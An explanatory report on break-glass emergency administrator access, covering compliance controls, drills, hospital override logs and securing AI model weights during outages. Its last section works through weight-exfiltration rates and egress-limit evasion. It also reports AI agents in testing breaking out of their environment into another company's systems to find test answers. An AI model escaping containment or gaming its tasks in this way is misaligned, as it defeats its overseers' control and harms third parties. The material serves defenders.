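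In the outage review of incident 318, reviewers would ask why one faulty rule could lock out every administrator and why nobody had tested it. In the access review, they would ask who used the account and whether someone had approved each action. The access review has to name Ruiz, since Lindqvist couldn't have found the false caller without knowing whom to interview. Naming Ruiz doesn't mean Ruiz deserves punishment, and requiring responders to call employees back on a known number before resetting a password would be more useful.

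The company should decide before an emergency which conduct leads to discipline. Reasonable grounds would include using the account when there is no incident, lending the key, hiding an action or tampering with a log. Honest mistakes in approved tasks and unapproved steps that the responder reported promptly would not be grounds for discipline. Someone who repeatedly exceeds the approved tasks can lose permission to use the account, with no further penalty.

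Responders may still worry that an admission in the outage review will count against them in the access review. The company can reduce that worry by basing the access findings on logs, release records and separate interviews. It can't promise complete confidentiality, because a court or regulator might demand the notes.

### What binding rules require

US federal agencies must apply controls from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). A minor update in August 2025 did not change AC-2, the control on account management. Under an enhancement, AC-2(2), organizations must automatically disable or remove emergency accounts after a period they choose. NIST exempts accounts of last resort, so in incident 318 the enhancement would cover temp-7 but not emergency-admin-1.

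FedRAMP sets the limit at 96 hours from last use for cloud services with moderate or high security requirements, according to Cloudaware's *AC-2(2) Automated Temporary and Emergency Account Management (M)(H)*. Each use restarts the 96 hours, so an intruder who signed in to temp-7 every three days could keep it active indefinitely. If the company mistakenly applied the limit to the sealed account and used that account only for a drill every 90 days, it would work for four days after each drill and be unavailable for the other 86.

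AC-2 also requires a process for changing a shared credential when someone leaves the group that uses it. It doesn't require a change after each use, so a responder who stays in the group and remembers the password could still use it long after the outage. Another enhancement, AC-2(4), requires automatic records of new, changed and removed accounts. Those records would help a reviewer find temp-7, but AC-2(4) doesn't mention policy exceptions.

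NIST covers dual authorization in a separate control, AC-3(2), and lets each organization choose which commands need it. It suggests rotating the duty among people to reduce collusion, and advises organizations to consider the risks of dual authorization when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. None of these controls requires two people to release an emergency credential.

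The US health-privacy rule requires healthcare providers, insurers and their suppliers to have "procedures for obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency" (*§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, in eCFR, the government's online copy). The rule concerns access to patients' information, so an administrator account alone may not be enough. A hospital whose record system is down may need printed or offline copies instead.

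The same provisions require a unique identifier for each user, identity checks for anyone seeking access, and mechanisms to record and examine activity. They don't cover changing a credential after emergency use or requiring two people to release it, and they set no deadline for examining the records. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed revisions in *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). But it has moved the projected date for the final version from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), so organizations still have to follow the existing text.

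The payment-card standard is binding through contracts rather than a general law. Two of its six conditions for shared accounts affect the closing procedure most directly: use must end when the exceptional circumstance ends, and every action must be attributable to an individual. The PCI Security Standards Council applies the requirement to all shared credentials, so responders who share a temporary account must also meet it.

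According to the testing procedures that WithPCI reproduces, an assessor checks compliance by examining account lists, documentation and policies, and by interviewing administrators. The procedures don't explicitly require the assessor to trace a logged action to a person, which would be a more convincing test. Under Requirement 8.2.2, management must approve the use of the account, but the credential doesn't have to be released by two people or changed after use.

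An organization could therefore comply with all of these provisions and still leave the same password in the envelope after an emergency. The Australian manual is stricter. *ISM-1614* (myctrl.tools) requires the custodian to change a break-glass credential after anyone else accesses it, including during a drill or when someone opens the envelope but never signs in to the account. It doesn't cover use by the custodian, so a company should extend the rule to custodians. The manual is not legally binding unless legislation or a lawful direction makes it so (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025).

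### What a drill has to prove

A useful drill tests the whole path, from the first phone call to the replacement credential. It has to establish four things:

- enough custodians answer and can reach the storage place;
- the credential signs in and can perform an administrative task;
- the alert arrives, and its recipient knows how to check it;
- the company can rotate the credential and sign in with the new one.

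KBY Technologies' *Entra ID Break-Glass Accounts* (2026), a guide for Microsoft administrators, describes a shorter drill. One person signs in while another records what happens, and they collect the credential from where it is actually stored. If they can't find it within a target time, they record a fault. They also check that no policy blocks the sign-in and that the alert reaches the right people. The drill changes no settings unless it finds a fault, so it is safe but doesn't test credential rotation.

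Microsoft still calls for these checks at least every 90 days, and also after changes in IT staff or in the company's subscriptions. The staff who carry them out should update the list of authorized users and confirm that nobody has registered a personal phone for the account. Microsoft also wants customers to change safe combinations regularly and whenever someone with access leaves.

Suppose an emergency account develops a fault once every two years on average, and only a drill reveals it. With drills every 90 days, each fault lasts about 45 days on average before someone finds it, so the account is broken about 6 percent of the time. Monthly drills would reduce this to about 2 percent, but they would take the credential out of the safe 12 times a year instead of four. Because a policy or staffing change can easily cause a fault, testing after each change is probably a better use of the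 extra effort than drilling monthly.

A company can test more often whether custodians are reachable, since a phone call doesn't expose the credential. One surprise call to each of five custodians every quarter gives 20 results a year. If 16 calls succeed, the best estimate of the success rate is 80 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 56 to 94 percent. Monthly calls, some at night, would give a more reliable figure for choosing the threshold.

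### How drills expose the credential or hide a real use

If two different people take part in each quarterly drill and the company never changes the PIN, eight people will know it after a year. Ending each drill with the full closing procedure prevents this and also tests rotation. The company should rotate credentials on one emergency account at a time, so a mistake doesn't disable both.

A drill can also hide the use of a stolen credential. If the security team expects a test between 10:00 and 12:00 and someone signs in with a stolen credential at 11:15, the analyst on duty may dismiss the alert as part of the drill. Microsoft's 2024 guidance describes a setting that suppresses alerts for a chosen period. Using it during a drill would make a real intrusion even easier to miss, so alerts should stay on.

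Microsoft advises telling security-monitoring staff about a drill beforehand. KBY Technologies points out that without a warning, the alert will look like an attack. The warning should describe the planned sign-ins precisely enough for staff to spot an extra one. If it lists one sign-in to emergency-admin-1 from workstation OPS-3 at about 10:30, the analyst can treat any other sign-in as an intrusion. Writing the plan in advance also prevents a person who misused the account from calling the misuse a drill afterward.

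The company can also test how an unprepared analyst responds by telling only the head of monitoring about the exercise. The head of monitoring watches the response and stops it before the analyst disables an account or calls the police. Everyone involved needs an agreed phrase for "this is now a real emergency", because a real outage could start during the exercise.

Okta, which provides sign-in services to other businesses, publicly announced a test on October 5, 2026. Pingoru's *Breakglass test for this quarter* (2026) reproduces the notice: "This is just a quarterly test. Not a real incident". The notice listed one affected cell, OK20. A cell is a separate copy of Okta's service for a group of customers. Another notice on Pingoru, from July 14, described a 19-minute quarterly test "to ensure the tooling works" in a different cell, but did not mention break-glass.

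The two notices are 83 days apart, which fits a quarterly schedule. They are good evidence that Okta rehearses regularly, but Okta doesn't say in either notice what it tested. The October test may have involved emergency administrator access, or only an emergency method of posting to the status page.

Pingoru, which collects outage notices automatically, listed the October test as a minor incident and offered to email readers when the service was back up. A company that feeds such notices into its own monitoring could have mistaken the test for an outage. Staff who see a harmless "breakglass" notice every quarter could also learn to ignore a real one. A public drill notice therefore needs a machine-readable label as well as an explanation for readers.

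## How often emergency access becomes routine

A security team can investigate every break-glass alert if there are two a year, but with one a day it will probably start to assume that each is harmless. The best evidence of how exceptions turn into daily practice comes from hospitals, where signed-in staff can override a permission check and the record system logs each override.

### What hospital logs contain

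In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined a hospital record system's access logs and found that overrides were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. They also concluded that checking the logs for misuse was infeasible, because the logs were huge and many of the recorded reasons were preset or uninformative.

Norwegian record systems often have two kinds of override. Staff use an ordinary override for legitimate work that the access rules didn't anticipate, such as answering a question about a patient who has gone home. They use an emergency override only in an emergency, and it usually requires extra steps, such as retyping a password.

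Hystad's Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (2014), reports figures from Rostad's later research at eight hospitals in central Norway. In one month, ordinary overrides made up 17 percent of record openings and emergency overrides 0.07 percent. The thesis also gives counts of 54,096 and 67, but the first implies a total of about 318,000 openings and the second about 96,000, so the exact rates are uncertain. Ordinary overrides were still clearly common and emergency ones rare. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, ordinary overrides accounted for about 15 percent of the documents staff opened.

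Hystad also obtained the August and September 2013 override log of Sørlandet Hospital, a trust with about 6,600 registered users. The log contained 33,577 overrides, or about 550 a day.

| Recorded reason | Overrides | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 29.9% |
| Inquiry from the patient's clinician | 6,733 | 20.1% |
| Follow-up work | 4,844 | 14.4% |
| Documents for public bodies, legal bodies and insurers | 4,375 | 13.0% |
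| Inquiry from the patient | 3,091 | 9.2% |
| Emergency | 180 | 0.5% |
| All other reasons | 4,323 | 12.9% |

Only about three overrides a day were for emergencies. Much of the rest was predictable office work. Secretaries averaged 19.9 overrides each over the two months, compared with 7.6 for senior doctors, and made more than a third of all overrides. Hystad suspects that some users choose the first convenient reason, which may inflate the "internal control" category.

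*Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) examines access to genetic reports at a large hospital in Porto, Portugal, before and after the hospital restricted it. Portuguese law lets only a defined group of professionals read these reports. From May 2009, anyone outside the group who tried to open one saw a warning about the law and the possible consequences, and had to give a reason to continue. By the end of 2012, people outside the group had made 5,608 attempts. They continued in 3,071 cases (55 percent) and gave up in 2,537.

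The warning seems to have stopped some people, but use of the override remained routine. People outside the group accounted for 84 percent of successful openings both before the change (842 of 1,001) and after it (3,071 of 3,638). Their successful openings rose from about 47 to 70 a month, while the number of genetic reports almost tripled. Some people who gave up may also have tried again later, since the three heaviest users of the override abandoned many attempts too.

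The reasons people entered suggest that the authorized group was too small. In 525 cases, the user wrote that they were the patient's doctor and had requested the test. One user overrode the restriction 131 times, always choosing the statement "I belong or should belong to the authorised group". A single conversation in 2009 could have settled whether the hospital should add that person to the group or tell them to stop.

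All these logs date from 2013 or earlier, and newer override rates are hard to find. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, tested ways of detecting suspicious access, but they used simulated logs. Hospitals with newer software may have very different rates.

### Why misuse is harder to count

A high override rate does not necessarily mean frequent misuse. The log can show that a secretary opened a record and selected "inquiry from the patient", but not whether the patient had called. Checking this means comparing the entry with other evidence, such as a phone record or an appointment, and no hospital can do that by hand for 550 overrides a day.

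Researchers have looked for ways to identify the accesses that deserve review. *Behavior analysis in the medical sector* (2018) describes a method for the Academic Medical Center in Amsterdam that compares each user's behavior with that of similar colleagues. Experts at the hospital found its insights meaningful. In *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals*, Stark, Gewald and colleagues (2018) sorted more than 60,000 transactions at a university medical center into plausible and questionable ones. The hospital's data protection officer could then concentrate on the questionable accesses instead of checking random samples.

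A nurse who covers one shift in another department may stand out from colleagues despite doing nothing wrong. Misuse can also look normal, for example when a doctor opens a neighbor's record among those of 30 genuine patients.

Hystad describes a pilot project at Oslo University Hospital in which software scored about 7.3 million record lookups for unusual patterns. It gave 150 of them an especially high score, and 29 went to department heads for follow-up, or about one in 250,000 lookups. That figure can't serve as a misuse rate, because the 29 were only suspected cases and the project tested just eight of the 17 suspicious patterns it had defined.

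In *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, reports on tests at four hospital trusts in 2014. None of the trusts systematically checked its logs on its own initiative, and the few checks they made were mostly at patients' request. Every trust's system accepted any word or character as a reason for an override. Riksrevisjonen concluded that a trust would discover snooping almost by chance.

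The audit also found that access could spread without further overrides. At the University Hospital of North Norway, one person's ordinary override opened the patient's record to other staff for 24 hours. They could then read it with their normal access, so a count of overrides would not include their access.

### Why hospital rates do not carry over to administrator accounts

There appear to be no comparable public figures for administrators' emergency access, whether for the root users of cloud accounts, engineers' emergency access to live systems at large technology firms, or the "firefighter" IDs that companies lend to staff for urgent work in business software. Suppliers publish plenty of advice on controlling such access, but a company has no industry average for judging whether six uses a year is high.

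Hospital rates can't fill this gap. A hospital has thousands of staff who can't predict which patient they will treat next, and a delay can harm that patient. The law may also require emergency access to records. An administrator's work is more predictable, and most of it can wait for approval. A hospital override may also take only a click and a reason, while getting a sealed key may require waking two custodians and driving to an office.

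The rates also measure different things. Even if 17 percent of record openings are overrides, the share of administrator sessions that use a break-glass account is probably far lower, because a sealed account takes much more effort to access.

The way exceptions become routine in hospitals is more likely to carry over to emergency accounts. People under time pressure tend to use the easiest method that works, so an administrator may come to prefer an emergency account if normal access takes longer. The risk is greatest where a password vault releases the shared credential within minutes. Routine use would also do more damage than in a hospital, because a shared account's log doesn't show who used it.

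### Why people come to rely on exceptions

Normal access may be too narrow for people's work. The secretaries at Sørlandet needed records for tasks that the access rules did not cover, so they repeatedly used overrides. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concludes that access rules should follow the process of care. For example, a hospital could give a secretary access to a record when an insurer requests documents, and end that access when the secretary has sent them.

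The same remedy works for administrators. Suppose an engineer opens the emergency account every month to renew a certificate because no ordinary role allows it. The company should create a role that can renew certificates and do nothing else, and let the engineer request it for an hour at a time.

The quick way to reduce overrides is to give everyone broader access, but this also increases risk. Sørlandet gave staff wider access than planned, partly because they found frequent overrides cumbersome. Riksrevisjonen found that staff at the four trusts it examined had access to more health information than their work required. A company that makes ten more people permanent administrators may also see emergency use fall, but the risk from their access will be constant rather than occasional.

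Slow approval also encourages routine use of emergency accounts. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on automated medicine cabinets in hospitals, links overrides to inconveniences such as queues at the cabinet. Overrides let nurses take a medicine before a pharmacist has checked the order, and the review describes timely prescriptions as one way to reduce their habitual use. Quick approvals are the equivalent in a company. If just-in-time access takes four hours and opening the safe that holds the emergency credentials takes 20 minutes, the company should add approvers or approve common tasks in advance.

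Staff may also be unsure what counts as an emergency. The medicine-cabinet review mentions confusion about which overrides the rules permit, possibly because of poor training. A break-glass procedure should therefore give examples, such as "nobody can sign in as an administrator", and counterexamples, such as "the approver is at lunch".

People have little reason to avoid an override if nobody asks about it. A reviewer who calls after every use gives them a reason, even if the call is friendly and lasts two minutes. The warning in Porto, which mentioned consequences, suggests that a modest deterrent can reduce overrides. However, the hospital's log doesn't record how many of the abandoned attempts were improper, so the warning may also have discouraged legitimate work.

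Stock reasons make routine use of emergency access harder to notice. According to Hystad, about a third of the most frequent override users at Rikshospitalet did not consciously choose a reason. One of the heaviest users in Porto typed the same explanation 124 times, saying they had requested the patient's test. This may have been true every time, but a reviewer who has seen the same explanation a hundred times is unlikely to check it.

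Adding reasons to the menu only partly solves the problem. Rostad recommended six more choices for the central Norwegian hospitals, including referrals and requests from relatives. The software at Sørlandet already had equivalents for four of them, and its users still asked for more. For an administrator account, an incident number that a reviewer can check is better than a menu. The reviewer should also be able to reject a reason and ask for a better one, which the administrator can supply after the repair.

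Informative reasons for overrides gave Rostad and Edsberg starting points for designing access rules that would make the same overrides unnecessary next time. They thought that more structured and detailed logs would make this kind of analysis very useful. A company can apply the idea by ending every review with a decision to change a permission, fix a recurring fault or leave things as they are.

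### How routine use hides misuse

Suppose a company's emergency account is misused once in a year, and every use raises an alert. If the account is also used legitimately twice that year, one alert in three is a misuse. If it is used legitimately 360 times, one alert in 361 is a misuse, so the reviewer has to find the same misuse among far more alerts.

| | 2 legitimate uses | 360 legitimate uses |
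|---|---|---|
| Alerts in the year, including one misuse | 3 | 361 |
| Chance that a given alert is the misuse | 33% | 0.28% |
| Time to review them all at 30 minutes each | 1.5 hours | 180.5 hours |
| Chance of finding the misuse with 12 hours of review | 100% | 6.6% |

The last row assumes that reviewers always recognize misuse in the alerts they examine, and that they choose 24 at random when they can't examine them all. Real reviewers would probably do worse in the busy case. Someone who has opened 200 harmless alerts expects the next one to be harmless too, and may spend five minutes on it instead of 30.

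Drills don't have to dilute the alerts in this way. Four drills a year would raise the quieter company's total from 3 to 7, but four of those alerts would match sign-ins that someone had described in advance, so the reviewer would still have only three to explain.

Automatic filtering can help the busier company. Software that flags 95 percent of misuse and 5 percent of legitimate use would flag about 18 of the 360 legitimate uses and probably the one misuse. A reviewer could examine all of these in less than ten hours, and about one in 20 would be a real misuse, compared with one in 361 without filtering.

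Those accuracy figures are assumptions, and real ones are hard to obtain. In one set of simulations by Yeng and colleagues, the best method had a precision of 0.655, so about a third of the cases it flagged were false alarms. The best precision was 0.998 with a different approach that classified behavior as malicious or nonmalicious. Precision depends on how common misuse is in the data, so a method that does well in a simulation with many attacks will produce a larger share of false alarms when only one use in 361 is improper.

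Separating emergencies from routine exceptions in the Sørlandet log would save reviewers a lot of work. At two minutes per entry, reviewing all 33,577 overrides would take about 1,120 hours, or full-time work for three people over the two months. Reviewing the 180 emergency overrides would take six hours. A hospital that mixed the two in one list would lose this advantage, as would a company that used the same account for outages and for convenience.

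### What to measure

A company can detect whether emergency access is becoming routine with a few counts. It should calculate them from the system's log rather than from the forms people fill in, because someone who uses the account for convenience may also skip the form.

| Measure | When to act |
|---|---|
| Uses per quarter, outside drills | Three or more, if two a year is normal |
| Uses while normal administrator access was working | Any |
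| Uses for the same reason within a year | The second one |
| Share of uses by one person or team | More than half, once there are at least four uses |
| Uses that nobody has reviewed after a week | Any |
| Typical wait for just-in-time access | Longer than it takes to get the sealed credential |
| Number of people with permanent administrator powers | An increase while emergency use falls |

The threshold in the first row comes from a short calculation. If genuine emergencies occur independently at an average of two a year, the average is 0.5 per quarter. The chance of at least three in a given quarter is then

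1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2) ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4 percent. Two or more would occur by chance in about 9 percent of quarters, so a second use deserves a normal review but isn't a sign of a trend. The threshold is only a prompt to look more closely, because one bad week at a provider could cause three outages in a row.

For a shared account, the company has to use its release records to calculate how much of the use came from one person or team. It should also count releases of the credential separately from sign-ins. Six releases and four sign-ins would mean that someone took the credential out twice without using it, or used it somewhere the log doesn't cover.

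Organizations should use these numbers to raise questions, not as targets. A manager whose bonus depends on zero emergency uses has a reason to discourage legitimate ones or label them as something else.

### Whether strict controls drive people to hidden workarounds

Making emergency access difficult may push people toward methods that nobody can see. An engineer who expects to wake three custodians and answer detailed questions might keep a copy of the password, leave an administrator session open or create a spare account. Recorded emergency use would fall, but the company would know less about who was using its most powerful permissions. On this view, the company is better off with frequent emergency access logged by name than with hidden workarounds.

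Hospital evidence makes this worry plausible. Riksrevisjonen found that staff at two of the four trusts had borrowed each other's usernames and passwords, which makes the name in the log unreliable. In Porto, the use of typed reasons fell by almost 60 percent in 2012 compared with the two previous years. Ferreira and colleagues considered several possible explanations, including that people were getting the same information from other programs or from paper, that they were using the override less often, and that there was a technical fault.

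Neither example shows that strict emergency controls caused workarounds. Riksrevisjonen reported the shared logins as a failure to follow sign-in rules, and the trusts' overrides were easy to use. Monitoring more clearly causes harm by deterring some people from legitimate access. Hystad cites a survey in which 5.1 percent of respondents had at least once skipped information they should have read because the system would record the access. In another survey, 14.7 percent agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something they needed for their work. Users at Sørlandet also said that overriding access made them feel distrusted and watched.

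An administrator might hesitate to take the emergency credentials from the safe while an outage gets worse. The company should therefore make clear in advance that using the account in a real emergency is part of the job, and reviewers should begin by asking what made it necessary. During the outage, a responder should need to give only an incident number and can explain the details the next day.

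This approach still leaves some difficulty at the start, because a shared account needs custodians and a witness. The company can make that tolerable by giving administrators an easier option, such as fast-tracked just-in-time access, for everything short of a lockout. The Norwegian hospitals had a similar arrangement, which may help explain why their emergency overrides were so rare. But they let use of the easier method grow beyond what anyone could review, so a company needs to track both kinds of access.

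Reviewers should also look directly for signs of workarounds, such as administrator accounts that nobody can explain, sessions that stay open for days and passwords that have not changed since the last drill. Ferreira and colleagues propose checking for a single login in use at several places at the same time. If emergency use drops to zero in a year with several lockouts, reviewers should ask how the administrators got back in.

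## An emergency path to model-weight storage

Routine use of emergency access is especially dangerous at an AI developer, because someone can copy model weights in a single session and run them for years without the developer's monitoring and safeguards. The developer still needs a way to repair the systems around the weights when normal sign-in fails.

### What developers have published about access

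*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which Anthropic published when it released the model Claude Opus 4, describes the company's normal procedure for access to model weights. An employee must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. An attacker who takes over one employee's account therefore can't reach the weights with that account alone.

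Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights, though it called these controls preliminary. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic explains that the weights are so large that copying them over a slow connection would give defenders time to notice and block a theft. It expected eventually to set the limits low enough to make an undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had compromised many of Anthropic's other systems.

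As with other just-in-time access, an outage could block the second person's approval. Anthropic lists single sign-on among its access controls but doesn't say whether approvals rely on it, and it doesn't describe an emergency path. It does list "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as unfinished work. Such an exception could be an emergency account or an old server that can't run the required software.

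OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is briefer and doesn't describe an emergency path either. For unreleased weights, it lists encryption, multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging. OpenAI also restricts outgoing traffic from running models by default. The framework is also OpenAI's public summary of its safety and security measures under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* covers an earlier description from the company, which included similar approvals and a tool for granting temporary access.

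Developers have a good reason to keep such a path private, since a full description would tell attackers whom to target, so their silence doesn't show that they lack one. But without any description, outsiders can't judge whether the emergency path is as strict as the normal one, and an attacker will choose the weaker of the two. A developer could safely publish whether an emergency path exists, how many people must act to open it, whether egress limits stay in force, and how often staff used it in the past year.

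### The SL5 draft standard

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, sets out five security levels for AI developers. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the paper maps 38 ways to attack model weights, by attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the most capable states. The task force, a nonprofit project whose participants include staff from AI developers, is turning the highest level into a technical standard. It says that current best practices at leading developers don't reach that level.

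Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published the task force's first draft in March. Four of its requirements would change how an emergency path works:

- Two people must authorize any operation on the weights, and at least one must belong to the highest of five clearance tiers.
- Systems that use the weights directly run in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connections.
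- Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave. All code must first pass testing and receive a digital signature.
- Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers must travel on encrypted drives.

The ban on interactive coding rules out the usual break-glass session, in which an administrator signs in and types the commands needed for the repair. The developer would have to write, test and sign its repair programs before the emergency. The record would also be better, since a reviewer can learn much more from "ran rollback program, version 12" than from an entry showing that an open-ended session began. However, a fault that nobody foresaw may have no matching program. The developer would then need people on call who can test and sign a new one at night.

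The physical rules also apply in emergencies: only people in the highest tier may enter the secure areas unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. The draft also bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones there, so a responder couldn't bring a mobile phone to read instructions or take a call. The camera that identified Ruiz and Chen in incident 318 would need an exception. A witness with a paper notebook and a recorder wired to the workstation's screen would fit the rules more easily.

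The draft has no rule for emergency access. It reproduces NIST's warning about dual authorization when safety requires an immediate response, but doesn't explain how a developer should reconcile the two. The rule is probably missing because the draft is unfinished. The draft covers only requirements that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and omits NIST's sections on contingency planning and incident response. The complete version will build on existing government standards. Thiergart and colleagues count availability among their security objectives, but leave open how to provide backups for network encryption devices that block all traffic when they fail.

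### Which emergencies require anyone to read the weights

Restoring a service rarely requires a person to read the weights. The chips that run a model need them unencrypted, but the engineer who restarts the server doesn't. Thiergart and colleagues want those chips to decrypt the weights internally, so that even an administrator of the surrounding server can't see them. They acknowledge that current commercial chips fall short of this.

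A developer can therefore sort emergency tasks by what needs the plaintext, and give each task the narrowest role that will do the job.

| Task | What needs plaintext weights | Narrowest role | Powers to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the service | The chips | Start the current signed release | Running any other software |
| Roll back an update | The chips | Choose an earlier release from an approved list | Choosing a release with known security flaws |
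| Restore sign-in | Nothing | Correct sign-in settings | Changing who can approve weight access |
| Stop a model | Nothing | Halt running copies and cut their connections | Restarting them or deleting weights |
| Recover encryption keys | Nothing | Restore a key backup into a hardware security module | Seeing the key or copying the weights |
| Move a copy | Nothing | Send encrypted files to a listed location | Using the decryption keys |

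Restoring sign-in may be the most dangerous of these tasks, even though it seems unrelated to the weights. If the weight storage accepts approvals from anyone in a group called "weight approvers", a person who controls the identity provider can add two accounts to that group and use them to approve a request. The storage should therefore keep its own list of approvers, identified by hardware keys registered there, and the sign-in repair role should not be able to change that list.

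A person who performs both of the last two tasks may be able to take the weights, because they would have both the encrypted files and the key to decrypt them. Neither is enough alone, so the developer should seal the two roles separately, with different custodians.

Moving copies of model weights can be part of an emergency response. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI then used restricted storage to isolate the checkpoints, or saved versions of the weights, of the research model family that was mainly responsible. It also removed the copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys.

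None of that work requires an engineer to read the weights. Suppose one key encrypts the weights and a second key encrypts the first, as in HashiCorp's Vault. If only the second key may have leaked, and the thief can't have obtained the encrypted copy of the first key, the developer can replace the second key without decrypting the weights. If the first key may have leaked, a program has to decrypt the weights and encrypt them again. For 2 terabytes of weights at 1 gigabyte a second, that takes about 33 minutes, and the people running the program see only its progress.

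A developer can reasonably leave the power to read or export plaintext weights out of every emergency role. The emergency most likely to require that power is a suspected fault in the weights, but an engineer can usually diagnose the fault by comparing the file's hash with a stored value and repair it by restoring a backup. Researchers who suspect that someone has altered a model's behavior may need to study its weights closely, but they can stop the model first and wait for normal approval.

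### Keeping the egress limit out of reach

The time a thief needs to send weights over a network is their size divided by the egress limit. At 10 megabytes (MB) a second, sending 2 TB of weights takes 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours. If an emergency role can raise the limit to 10 GB a second, the thief can send the same weights in 200 seconds, possibly before anyone has read the alert.

| Egress limit | Time for 2 TB to leave | Share that could leave in a one-hour session |
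|---|---|---|
| 1 MB/s | 23 days | 0.18% |
| 10 MB/s | 56 hours | 1.8% |
| 100 MB/s | 5.6 hours | 18% |
| 10 GB/s | 200 seconds | All of it |

These figures assume that one limit covers all the traffic leaving the environment. If each of 20 machines has its own limit of 10 MB a second, a thief who controls them all can send the weights out in 2.8 hours. A thief can also shrink the weights from 2 TB to 500 GB by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16. Sending them would then take about 14 hours at 10 MB a second. The smaller model is less accurate but often still useful.

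The limit also depends on someone noticing the theft in time. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents began reaching the internet on July 8, and OpenAI didn't detect the suspicious internal activity that led to their discovery until July 19. The agents were looking for answers to their test tasks, not weights, but in 11 days a thief sending data at 10 MB a second could remove 9.5 TB, or more than four copies of the example model. The limit would have to be below about 2.1 MB a second to keep a whole copy from leaving in that time.

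Counting total outgoing data can help detect a slow theft, but ordinary traffic complicates the count. A service that sends customers 3 MB of answers a second sends out 2 TB in less than eight days. An alarm therefore has to compare the outgoing data with the amount the answers should have produced. Thiergart and colleagues recognize a related limit on their cap, which works only if the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately leaves the enclave. They suggest reducing that data, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answer.

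No emergency account should be able to change the limit. The safest arrangement is a hardware device with no remote controls that only two people from a separate team can adjust in person. After its incident, OpenAI added controls meant to stop AI workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. The same principle should apply to administrators with emergency powers, because an intruder may have stolen their credentials.

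The independent log needs the same separation. It should record every use of an emergency role, every request for a decryption key and the reading on the egress meter. Since these records also leave the protected environment, the developer has to include them when it sets the egress limit.

Someone will eventually ask to lift the limit because a data center is flooding or a storage system is failing. A developer can prepare by keeping an encrypted copy of the weights at a second site. Without that copy, staff can carry encrypted drives out of the building under guard while other custodians keep the keys.

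A drill can test whether the limit applies to emergency accounts. Someone signs in with each account and tries to send 1 GB of meaningless data to an outside test machine. With a limit of 10 MB a second, the transfer should take at least 100 seconds. If it finishes sooner, the account can bypass the limit.

### A night-time outage at an AI lab

Suppose a lab has three sealed emergency credentials. The first can repair sign-in settings, the second can restart a service or roll back an update, and the third can recover encryption keys. None can read the weights, change the 10 MB/s egress limit or edit the independent log. For each credential, Park can open the safe that holds the hardware key, and Moreau knows the PIN. One night, a faulty update makes the identity provider reject every employee's sign-in.

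| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 01:52 | The faulty update takes effect | Rejected sign-ins |
| 02:04 | Novak, the engineer on call, phones the duty manager, Adeyemi, who opens incident 27 | Paper incident form |
| 02:12 | Adeyemi approves use of the sign-in credential | Reason and time on the form |
| 02:31 | Park takes the first key from the safe | Signed release record |
| 02:38 | Moreau enters the PIN, and Novak signs in | Screen recording, witness notes and an alert |
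| 02:47 | A power fault restarts a third of the model's servers, which then wait for an engineer's approval | Server log |
| 02:58 | Adeyemi approves the restart credential, and Park releases it | Form and release record |
| 03:03 | Novak starts the current signed release | Program name and version |
| 03:10 | Haas, a storage engineer, asks to lift the egress limit, and Adeyemi refuses | Request and refusal on the form |
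| 03:24 | Novak reverses the update, and staff can sign in again | Old and new settings |
| 03:31 | Novak signs out of both accounts, and Park returns the keys to the safe | Sign-outs and release record |

Adeyemi releases only the first credential at 02:12 because the model is still running and nobody needs to restart anything. The security desk confirms each release with Park by phone.

Haas wants to send a copy of the weights to another site in case the remaining servers fail too. The worry is reasonable, but the weights are in separate storage that the power fault didn't affect, and the lab already has an encrypted copy elsewhere. At 10 GB a second, 3 TB could leave in five minutes, which is more than the whole model. Adeyemi also couldn't have lifted the limit alone, because it takes two people from the network team to adjust the device.

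After 03:31, the custodians and administrators follow the usual closing steps. The next morning Sato, a reviewer from another department, compares the records. The storage log shows that only the model's servers requested the decryption key, and they did so to load the signed release. The list of people who can approve weight access hasn't changed. The screen recording shows Novak performing only the two approved tasks.

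Sato then checks the egress meter. The emergency session lasted 53 minutes, so the limit allowed at most 31.8 GB out. The meter recorded 9.9 GB, of which 9.5 GB were answers to customers and 0.4 GB were copies of logs. Sato can't prove that nobody hid pieces of the weights among the answers. But even if all 9.9 GB were stolen weights, the thief would have only 0.5 percent of the model. Sato doesn't have to trust Novak, Park or Moreau for this check, as long as none of them can alter the meter.

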